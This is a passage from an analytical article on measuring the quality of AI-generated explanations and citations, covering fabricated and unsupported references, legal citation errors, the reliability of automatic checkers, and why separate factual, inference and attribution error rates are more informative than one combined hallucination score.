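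Partial support is the other weak point, since the fourth sentence scores zero although page E supports half of it. *MAVIS* (2025) gives half credit in such cases, which would raise recall to 3.5/5, or 70%. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) instead splits sentences into smaller claims, on the grounds that scoring whole sentences rewards unnaturally short ones. Splitting the fourth sentence in two would give six claims, four of them supported, or 67%. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human annotators judge each citation. A citation that partly supports a sentence counts towards precision only if the sentence's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. On the original five sentences, this again gives a precision of 4/6.

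These measures don't show whether an answer is good. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first search result and citing it, so they scored correctness separately. In their tests of ChatGPT, which are now old, the model scored 40.4 for correctness and 73.6 for citation recall when it answered from passages it had been given. When it answered from memory and a program attached the best-matching passage afterwards, correctness was nearly the same, at 38.3, but citation recall dropped to 26.7.

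### The ways a citation can fail

A recall of 0 doesn't show what went wrong, and the repair depends on the failure:

- There is no citation where one is due. The writer has to find a source.
- The source doesn't exist. The writer has to find a real one or drop the claim.
- The source is real but is the wrong one, such as a page of ticket prices cited for a height. The claim can stand if another source supports it.
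- The source is the right one, but the answer misrepresents it. The claim has to change.
- The source supports only part of the claim. The writer can add a second source or cut the rest.

Technical subjects need their own rules for distinguishing partial from full support. For example, under the instructions for *MedCite* (2025), an evaluation of medical citations, an article about a class of treatments is at most partial support for a statement about one treatment in that class.

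Legal citations can go wrong in more ways because they have more parts: the name of the case, the volume and page where the decision begins, the exact page that supports the point, often a quotation, and the proposition that the case is supposed to establish. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, derived five types of error from filings in US courts:

- **Non-existent citation.** One plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real case.
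- **Case name mismatch.** The name belongs to one case and the reference number to another.
- **Incorrect page.** The case is right, but the cited page doesn't contain the point. Lawyers call this exact page reference a pincite.
- **Misquotation.** The words in quotation marks don't appear in the decision.
- **Misrepresented content.** A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a plaintiff must show in a defamation case, but the decision contains nothing on that question.

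Some of these errors pass the "according to this source" test. Liu and colleagues created misquotations for their benchmark by replacing a word or two with synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". The source still supports the meaning, but a court would object to presenting the altered words as a quotation. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, also scores applicability, separately from whether the source exists and whether the report describes it faithfully.

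### Sources that do not exist

Language models with web search still sometimes give invented links, even though they can copy the address of a page they have just found. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten systems with web search had given in answer to research questions. If a link failed to open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called the link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it had none.

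Between 5% and 18% of the links failed to open, depending on the system. Hallucinated links, which also had no archived copy, ranged from 3.0% of links for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep-research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study's two deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the simpler search systems. This difference comes from Gemini alone, since OpenAI's agent hallucinated only 3.5%.

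None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy. This suggests that the models wrote these addresses from memory or by analogy, because a search engine with an out-of-date index would return some pages that once existed.

Rao and colleagues describe their figures for hallucinated links as lower bounds, but this is doubtful because a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would count as hallucinated. The ten systems date from 2024 and 2025, but the newer models in a second test, on expert questions in 32 fields, still produced dead links: 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

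Many scores for citation quality assume that the evaluator can retrieve the cited page. If f is the share of links that are fabricated, and s is the share of the remaining citations that support their claims, then the share of all citations that give support is

(1 − f) × s.

If 13.3% of links are fabricated and 80% of the rest support their claims, a score that skips the fabricated links would be 80%, although only 69% of all the citations support their claims. If the evaluator also skipped the stale links, the true figure would be 65%.

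Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests a link and looks it up in a web archive, and let them correct their own answers. The share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not determine the status of another 10% to 20%, often because the site blocked automated visitors. In a sample of these, most opened in an ordinary browser or were blocked rather than dead. The tool tests only whether a page exists, so it can't directly improve how well citations support their claims.

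References to papers contain more details that can be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search on, the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for full reference entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Most of the errors were omissions. Of the fields that could be checked, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from a different paper or version.

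The last two categories point to different causes. An invented page number has no source, while a substituted one shows that the model found or remembered the wrong record. Accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for recent ones, so the models seem to rely on memory even when they can search. After the models revised their entries against publishers' records, 78.3% of the entries were fully correct.

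Invented references have already caused harm in law, where Liu and colleagues count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and checked whether each cited case existed under the name given. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models failed this check. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from 2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to look up.

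### When the database is incomplete

A program can confirm that a source exists by finding its citation in a database. If the program doesn't find the citation, the source may be invented, or the database may lack it. The benchmark from Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the others by searching elsewhere.

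In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how much this can distort a published rate. Four commercial models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program extracted every article of law they cited and looked for it in a database of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited in decisions. Each answer's score was the share of its citations found in the database.

Ovcharov scored the same 400 answers against two versions of the database, made ten weeks apart. The share of the models' citations that appeared to be hallucinated fell from 15% to 21% with the first version, which held about 467,000 citation records, to between 0.1% and 1.1% with the second, which held 331 million. The higher rates had seemed to be confirmed by an earlier study of commercial legal research tools, which found similar rates of 17% to 33%.

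The models and their answers had not changed. A fifth system answered a question about customs violations by citing articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, the six articles on liability for customs offences. The smaller database contained none of them, so all six counted as hallucinations. Ovcharov used a separate register of legislation to check all 54 of this system's distinct citations that had been flagged as missing from the smaller database, and every one was a real article.

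The larger database flagged only four articles. Two were invented, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. The third was a real article that no court in the database had cited. Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth. It may be a repealed article, in which case the model made a mistake but didn't invent it.

To rule out other differences between the two versions of the database, Ovcharov drew random samples from the larger one. A sample the size of the smaller database reproduced its scores to within 0.018 on average. The differences between models in the smaller database were too small to support a ranking, and a fuller database doesn't solve this problem. Once the database contains nearly every real article, all four models score close to 100%, and with 100 questions the remaining differences can't be separated from chance. The measure is still fairly precise at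 flagging invented articles, but it can't detect a real article that the model cites for the wrong purpose.

### Working links to pages that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated the existence of a source from its support for a claim in a test of 14 models. Each model ran as a deep-research agent on questions from two existing benchmarks. The evaluation had four stages:

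1. An ordinary program split each report into sentences and paired them with their links. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it.
2. "Link Works" tested whether the page opened.
3. For "Relevant Content", a language model judged whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence.
4. For "Fact Check", a language model compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence passed if the page supported it or was consistent with it. It failed if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain.

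The second column shows how often the model produced a report with usable citations.

| Model | Reports with citations | Link works | Page is relevant | Passes "Fact Check" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
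| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
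| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 frontier models (all those in the table except Pixtral, Llama and GPT-OSS), more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed "Fact Check". A reader who just checks that a link opens, and perhaps glances at the headline, would miss most of the failures.

Onweller and colleagues call the last column "factual accuracy", but it measures whether the cited sources support the claims. GPT-5 Mini's score of 38.9% therefore doesn't mean that 61% of its claims were false.

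Some features of the method probably lower the scores. The evaluation judges each link separately, so a comparison of two heights that cites one page for each would fail twice, because neither page alone supports the comparison. A link at the end of a passage may also count against earlier sentences that it was not meant to support.

The length of the page text may also affect the scores. For the relevance check, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, usually less than a thousand words. They don't say whether "Fact Check" used the whole page or the same shortened text. If it used the shortened text, a claim based on a table near the end of a long report would fail even though the page supports it. But counting a page as support when it is merely "consistent" with a claim could raise the scores.

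The number of questions per model is also unclear. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130, but success rates such as 96.7% and 93.3% can't come from 130 questions. All the rates in that column fit 30 questions or a multiple of 30. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but the gap between relevance and support is too wide and consistent to be due to sampling chance.

### Does more searching help?

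Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, passes "Fact Check" | Claude Opus 4.6, passes "Fact Check" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22. The paper's headline drop of about 42% is the average of these two falls, so it is also in percentage points. The rates of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% throughout.

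Claude's decline is gradual and mostly over by 50 calls. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline comes between 2 and 10 calls, little changes between 10 and 100, and another 20 points are lost between 100 and 150. The researchers don't report how many claims they checked at each depth, so it's hard to tell whether GPT-5.4's sudden drops would recur.

Their explanation is information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. That is plausible, but a longer search may also change what the model writes. If it leads to more specific claims, or to more sentences that combine several pages, the score would fall even if the model handled each page equally well, since "Fact Check" judges pages one at a time. An experiment that fixed the claims and varied only the number of pages would help to separate these explanations. Tracing each bad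 citation to the step that produced it would also help, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) does this for multi-agent deep-research systems.

Shorter answers may be better supported by their sources. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of Google's AI Overviews in which one claim in nine lacked support from its source. The systems and methods differ too much for a direct comparison with the deep-research figures. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all were bad at citing news.

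### How often the checkers are wrong

Nearly all these support rates depend on a program to classify claims as supported or unsupported. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested such programs on examples from seven datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned for the task, had a macro-F1 of 77.7 on the kinds of data it had trained on and 81.9 on other kinds. No model scored above 62 on questions written by specialists.

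Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two-thirds, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw an inference that people draw naturally. In another 26.8%, the model had been given only an extract of the web page, while the human annotators had read the whole page. A checker that works from shortened pages can therefore make many mistakes even when it reads them correctly.

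Those models are obsolete, but newer ones still make mistakes. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight recent models on the same relevance and support checks that Onweller and colleagues used. The test was a long report on 25 topics in which the researchers planted errors. One false sentence describes a Taylor series, a way of approximating functions in calculus, as a finite sum. The textbook page it cites is relevant but contradicts the claim, because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

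When judging support, the eight models had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.75 for passing citations and Cohen's kappa of 0.58 to 0.70. These figures are lower than the older ones, but the test was harder because only 18.4% of the citations deserved to pass. A judge that passed everything would have had an F1 of 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but the models' margins of error overlapped, so paying for an expensive judge brought no clear gain.

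The correct labels also came partly from models. Six models labelled every citation, and a human reviewer checked their decisions and settled disagreements. On the 115 support decisions where the models disagreed, each matched the reviewer only 43% to 67% of the time.

Leung and colleagues also found that judges with similar F1 scores made different kinds of mistakes, with some too lenient and others too strict. This changes the rates they report. If r is the true share of citations that support their claims, a is the share of bad citations that the judge accepts, and b is the share of good ones that it rejects, the judge will report

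r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a.

Suppose a is 10% and b is 25%. The judge would report 23% for a model whose true rate is 20%, and 62% for a model whose true rate is 80%. It overstates the lower rate and understates the higher one, so the gap between the models shrinks from 60 points to 39. An evaluator who has measured a and b on human-labelled examples can estimate r by solving the formula for it, if the error rates stay the same on the new text.

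Two judges can also report nearly the same support rate while disagreeing about which claims are supported. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two automatic judges scored 9,226 claims and found support for 51.2% and 52.1% of them, but they agreed on only 74.9% of the claims (kappa 0.50). The support rate depends on the cut-off too. One judge gave each claim a probability of support, and raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the support rate for one group of answers from 49.3% to 28.2%.

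Combining several judges doesn't solve this, according to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026). A majority vote averages the judges' different thresholds without showing which threshold is right, so the evaluator still needs some examples with known answers.

Agreement can be much higher when the categories have precise definitions. In an audit for *LegalCiteTrust*, an expert and the automatic judge agreed with an overall kappa of 0.82. That figure combines existence, fidelity and applicability, so it can't be compared directly with scores for support alone.

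In the legal benchmark from Liu and colleagues, models used legal databases and web search to find planted errors in excerpts from briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one. A law clerk who will look up every flagged case may prefer GPT-5, while someone without time to do so would probably be better off with Claude.

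GPT-5's success also depended on the type of error. It found 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. The page numbers for many decisions are available only in paid databases, and about a fifth of the decisions that the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Besides the planted errors, the checkers found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made themselves in briefs filed before 2022, so some flags that looked like false alarms were correct.

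## Why not give an explanation a single score?

Evaluators can check an explanation's facts, inferences and citations separately, but many publish one "hallucination rate" that merges the results. A single rate is easy to quote and compare, but readers can't tell from it which kinds of error were found, and those who guess are often wrong.

### Eight patterns

An explanation can pass or fail each of the three tests, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. In the examples below, a model answers the question "Does Mercury have a shorter year than the Earth?" The correct answer is yes, since Mercury goes round the Sun in 88 days. Every example ends with "so Mercury's year is shorter".

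| Claim and cited page | Claim true? | Conclusion follows? | Source supports claim? | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit takes 88 days; the page gives 88 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Mercury's orbit takes 88 days; the page is about the metal | Yes | Yes | No | The link |
| Mercury is the smallest planet; the page confirms this | Yes | No | Yes | The argument |
| Mercury's orbit takes 58 days; the page wrongly gives 58 | No | Yes | Yes | The figure and the source |
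| Mercury is the smallest planet; the page is about the metal | Yes | No | No | The argument and the link |
| Mercury's orbit takes 58 days; the page gives 88 | No | Yes | No | The figure |
| Mercury has two moons; the page wrongly gives it two | No | No | Yes | Everything |
| Mercury has two moons; the page is about the metal | No | No | No | Everything |

A test that failed any explanation with an error would give seven of these patterns the same result, even though one needs only a new link and another needs rewriting from scratch. The number of errors doesn't determine how much work the correction takes either. For example, the explanation that gives 58 days and cites a page with the right figure has two errors, but changing 58 to 88 fixes both.

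A single number can distinguish all eight patterns. An evaluator could give 1 point for a false claim, 2 for a bad inference and 4 for a bad citation, so that each pattern has its own total from 0 to 7. The total encodes three separate labels, but averaging totals loses that information. An average of 2 could mean that every explanation has only a bad inference, or that half have only a bad citation and the rest have no errors.

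### The arithmetic of a combined rate

Let F, E and A be the shares of explanations that contain a factual, an entailment and an attribution error. The share U that contains at least one error must lie within these limits:

max(F, E, A) ≤ U ≤ min(1, F + E + A).

If each type of error affects 10% of explanations, then U, the share with at least one error, is between 10% and 30%. It is 10% if the same explanations contain all three types, and 30% if no explanation contains more than one. If the types occur independently, U is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

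Someone who knows only that U is 27.1% can't work out the individual error rates. The factual, entailment and attribution error rates could each be anywhere from 0 to 27.1%.

The overlap between errors also determines how much a repair changes the score. Suppose a developer eliminates every factual error and changes nothing else:

| Overlap | Combined rate before | Combined rate after |
|---|---|---|
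| All three errors in the same explanations | 10% | 10% |
| Independent errors | 27.1% | 19% |
| No explanation has more than one error | 30% | 20% |

With complete overlap, the developer has removed a third of the errors and the score hasn't moved.

Two systems with the same combined rate can therefore need quite different work. Here are two invented ones, each of which has written 1,000 explanations:

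| Errors in the explanation | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 700 |
| Factual only | 30 | 40 |
| Entailment only | 20 | 200 |
| Attribution only | 220 | 20 |
| Factual and entailment | 0 | 30 |
| Factual and attribution | 20 | 0 |
| Entailment and attribution | 10 | 10 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Systems 1 and 2 both have a combined error rate of 30%. A tool that repaired every citation would lower the rate to 8% for System 1, but only to 28% for System 2. A tool that repaired every inference would lower it to 28% for System 1 and 10% for System 2. Readers can also rely on System 1's arguments more often, because it gives true reasons that support its conclusion in 920 cases, compared with 720 for System 2.

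Publishing three separate rates is better than publishing one, but to predict the effect of a repair, a developer also needs the number of explanations with each combination of errors. System 1 has 250 explanations with an attribution error, and repairing the citations makes only 220 of them error-free because the other 30 also have other errors.

### Early evidence that the scores can move apart

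*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) measured two of these properties in four models that are now obsolete. Its synthetic questions came with a short list of facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", mixed with irrelevant ones. The model had to say who hangs out with a student and give the two facts that show it. Worked examples in the prompt put the explanation either before or after the answer.

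"The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning" calls an explanation factual if it agrees with the supplied text, and consistent if a reader would take it to entail the model's answer. The paper also labels InstructGPT's explanations for harder questions from HotpotQA. These questions require linking facts from different paragraphs, and the supplied text includes misleading paragraphs.

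| Model and questions | Factual, explaining before | Factual, explaining after | Consistent, explaining before | Consistent, explaining after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, synthetic | 72.8% | 51.6% | 64.8% | 95.2% |
| OPT, synthetic | 77.2% | 64.0% | 47.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3, synthetic | 59.2% | 52.4% | 64.8% | 83.2% |
| text-davinci-002, synthetic | 91.6% | 83.2% | 85.2% | 96.4% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | 79.6% | 69.2% | 91.2% | 82.0% |

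When InstructGPT explained its answers to the synthetic questions after giving them instead of before, factuality was 21 percentage points lower and consistency was 30 points higher. The average of the two rose from 68.8% to 73.4%, so a single averaged score would have shown an improvement even though nearly half the explanations now misreported the text. The two rates also don't determine whether more explanations were both factual and consistent. That share could have been anywhere from 37.6% to 64.8% with the explanation first, and from 46.8% to 51.6% with the answer first.

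This may be because a model that has already given an answer can write whatever sentences would justify it, whether or not they match the text. The other three models showed the same trade-off on the synthetic questions, though GPT-3's drop in factuality is small enough to be chance with 250 questions. The trade-off isn't a general rule, because both of InstructGPT's scores fell on the HotpotQA questions.

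Two of InstructGPT's HotpotQA answers show the difference between factuality and consistency. In one, the text gave 24 volumes for a manga series, but the model's explanation gave 64, the figure for another series in the text, and the model answered 64. That explanation is consistent with the answer but not factual. In the other, the explanation correctly reported that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but the model then named Atzerodt as the older man.

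In the synthetic questions, the supplied text determines what is true, so an explanation that contradicts it makes a factual error in the sense used here. But the HotpotQA questions are about the real world, and the text supplied with them can be false. One misleading paragraph describes Tim Minchin as a nineteenth-century President of the United States, and an explanation that repeated this false claim would count as factual.

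Ye and Durrett also asked which property better predicted whether an answer was correct. For each property, they calculated how often the explanation had it and the answer was right, or the explanation lacked it and the answer was wrong. Factuality matched correctness more often in eight of the ten settings with figures for both properties. The exceptions were InstructGPT and OPT on the synthetic questions when the explanation came before the answer. In OPT's case, factuality matched correctness only 45.6% of the time, because the model often copied the text correctly and then gave a wrong answer.

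When InstructGPT explained its answer after giving it, its explanations scored 89.6% for factuality and 57.2% for consistency. Consistency was of little use there because nearly every explanation was consistent, whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers then took the model's top five answers to each question and rejected any whose explanation wasn't factual, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. This filter depended on their having scored factuality separately.

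An answer can contain more than one kind of error. In *Face4RAG* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), six models answered 200 questions in Chinese, each with a reference text, and people labelled the 1,200 answers. Of the answers that were inconsistent with their reference text, 73.8% contained material that wasn't in it, 28.3% misreported it, and 7.0% contained a logical fallacy, such as a cause that the text doesn't support. The mix of errors differed from model to model.

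These shares add up to about 109%, so some inconsistent answers, but at most about 9%, were labeled with more than one kind of error. The true overlap may be larger, because annotators were instructed to assign a specific error type to each inconsistent answer. As in the earlier study, every label concerns agreement with the supplied text, so an answer that adds a true fact from elsewhere counts as an error.

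### What "17% to 33%" measures

The best-known combined rate comes from a study of legal research tools. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial tools that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model. They wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them in advance and graded every response by hand.

The graders first marked each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it was correct, they also judged its citations. Suppose a response correctly states that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

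- It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right.
- It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning.
- It is ungrounded if it cites nothing.

Magesh and colleagues then merged these labels into three outcomes. A response is accurate if it is correct and grounded, hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. They reasoned that an ungrounded response is only incomplete because, without citations, it doesn't make a false claim about a source.

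| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The figures are rounded, and the journal version by Magesh and colleagues (2025) reports the same pattern. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when answering from memory.

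Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI scored the same on overall hallucination rate but had different problems. Excluding incomplete responses, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's responses were hallucinated, compared with 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Ask Practical Law AI's overall rate was low largely because it so often gave no usable answer. It searched only a collection of practice articles, so it lacked many of the documents it needed.

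The causes of hallucination also differed between tools. Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated responses with the documents each tool had retrieved, and allowed more than one cause per response. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated responses from Lexis+ AI, and reasoning errors to 28%. The figures were 34% and 49% for Ask Practical Law AI, and 20% and 61% for Westlaw's tool. The percentages for the first two tools are each based on fewer than 40 responses. The results suggest that better search would help Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant documents but misinterpreted them.

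"Reasoning error" is broader here than entailment error. In one example, Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a court had recognised players' full rights to the digital content they created in the game *Second Life*. The passage in the decision described an announcement by the company that ran the game, so the claim attributed a party's statement to the court. This is a misrepresented source rather than a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises.

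The combined rate loses other distinctions. The results section doesn't divide the hallucinated responses into incorrect and misgrounded ones. An incorrect response with a bad citation counts only as incorrect, because the graders judged citations only in correct responses. A claim with no citation where one is due is an attribution error by the definition used here, but it doesn't count towards the hallucination rate.

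### The dispute over the word

The companies that sell these tools used "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that this can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. By that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question would be hallucination-free. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it linked to a real case by someone else. LexisNexis later told customers that its promise was "not perfection", but it continued to describe its linked citations as hallucination-free.

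One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible response that was completely false. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), the head of Westlaw product management, preferred the term "errors" because people often define hallucination as fabrication, which is only one kind of error.

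The dispute was also about the numbers. Thomson Reuters put the accuracy of its Westlaw tool at about 90% in internal tests based on how customers use it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), while the study put it at 42%. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, including ones about overturned cases and conflicts between courts, and they don't present their figures as the rate for everyday use. Both numbers could be right for the questions tested, but outsiders can't check the company's without its test data.

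Separate labels would have settled the argument about words. The companies could report how many citations lead to real documents, the researchers could report how many support the claims they are cited for, and both figures could be correct. Tests of research agents have found that far more citations have working links than support their claims.

### How readers misquote a combined rate

In a 2026 study showing how an incomplete database can make real citations look invented, Ovcharov writes that Magesh and colleagues found "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses". This is wrong, because their rate also includes false statements of law and real cases cited for something they don't establish. Ovcharov also lists GPT-4 among the systems tested, although GPT-4's rate was well outside that range.

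The mistake matters because the two studies' rates, which could be similar only by coincidence, had seemed to confirm each other. Ovcharov's figure is the share of citations missing from a database, while the other is the share of responses that contain a false statement or a misused source.

Stanford HAI, the institute for human-centred AI at the researchers' own university, simplified the result when it announced that two of the tools "produced incorrect information more than 17% of the time". That rate also includes correct answers with misused sources.

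### What newer tests add

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) scored three newer legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on about 200 research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. They marked accuracy, the quality of the cited sources and clarity separately, and these counted for 50%, 40% and 10% of the final score.

The AI products had final scores of 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for the lawyers. The legal tools averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher on sources. After weighting, that lead adds 2.4 points to the final score, so a law firm choosing a tool for its citations would learn more from the separate marks.

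The weights also let an answer's strengths make up for disqualifying flaws. A substantively wrong answer could score 50% if it cited all the expected sources in clear prose, and an otherwise perfect answer with no citations could score 60%.

An average accuracy score doesn't show how many responses contain errors. Graders gave each response up to three points for accuracy. An average of 80% could mean that 20% of responses got no points and the others got three. It could also mean that 60% got two points, the mark for a mostly correct answer with minor errors or omissions, and 40% got three. Scores of 78% to 81% therefore don't support the LLRX article's inference that about one response in five contains errors.

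Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis took part, so the test can't show whether their tools have improved since 2024. A Sixth Circuit case from April 2026, *United States v. Farris*, shows that one kind of error persists. A lawyer had drafted his briefs with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. The cases he cited were real, but three quotations weren't, and the main brief described the court as reversing a longer sentence in a case where it had upheld one. The judges ruled that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". One case can't establish an error rate, but these briefs would have passed a check for fabricated cases.

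LLRX also describes a trial in which 127 law students did legal tasks with different kinds of help. Those using a tool that searched legal sources had about the same rate of hallucinations as those using no AI. Those using OpenAI's o1-preview without a search tool produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. A single score for the o1-preview group would depend on how the evaluator weighed the better analysis against the hallucinations.

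### The case for one score

There are good reasons to want a single score. Readers have to decide whether to rely on an explanation, and three percentages don't settle whether they should. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs a way to rank them.

The evidence above suggests that errors of fact, inference and citation often occur separately, so one label would lose information that three labels keep. In Ye and Durrett's synthetic questions, the two scores moved in opposite directions, and in the Chinese study, relatively few of the inconsistent answers had more than one kind of error. In REVEAL, far more answers had an unsupported step than an illogical one.

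Expense is a stronger objection to separate scores, but a sound combined label needs most of the same work. Magesh and colleagues graded every response by hand because they didn't trust language models to judge the use of legal authority, and they describe the work as expensive and slow. Even with a combined label, an annotator has to run all three checks to declare an explanation free of errors. The label saves work only when one check fails and the annotator skips the rest. If 70 of 100 explanations pass all three checks, stopping at the first failure saves at most 60 of 300 checks, or 20%.

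Annotators disagree more when they have more categories to choose from. Two people may both see that a step is wrong while one blames the fact and the other the inference, and under a combined label they would agree. Magesh and colleagues report 85.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.77 on a sample of 48 responses, but these figures are for merged outcomes, so a dispute over whether a response was incorrect or misgrounded wouldn't have counted as disagreement. But when two annotators tested the UIPCA scheme, they disagreed more often about where the first error was than about what kind it was.

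The best answer to these objections is to label the three errors separately and then compute the verdict from the labels. A simple rule would be:

1. The explanation fails if it fails any test that matters for its purpose.
2. It passes if it passes all of those tests.
3. Otherwise, the verdict is undecided.

All three tests matter for a court filing, but someone who only wants a sound argument about familiar facts may not need the citations. For each of the two invented systems, 70% of explanations pass all three tests. Without the citation test, 92% of System 1's explanations pass and 72% of System 2's. An evaluator who labelled each type of error can calculate both sets of results from the same labels, but one who recorded only the overall verdict would have to mark all 2,000 explanations again. If annotators agree that a step is wrong but not why, they can record the error type as disputed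 and still fail the explanation.

This rule has its own drawback, because the checkers' mistakes accumulate. If each check wrongly fails 5% of good explanations, independently of the others, the combined verdict will wrongly fail 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of them. An evaluator therefore has to test both the combined verdict and the three individual checks against human judgement.

### What existing labels cover

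Counting the eight patterns in real explanations would require all three labels on the same text. For finding the error, they should also be on the same steps. The datasets discussed so far each cover part of this:

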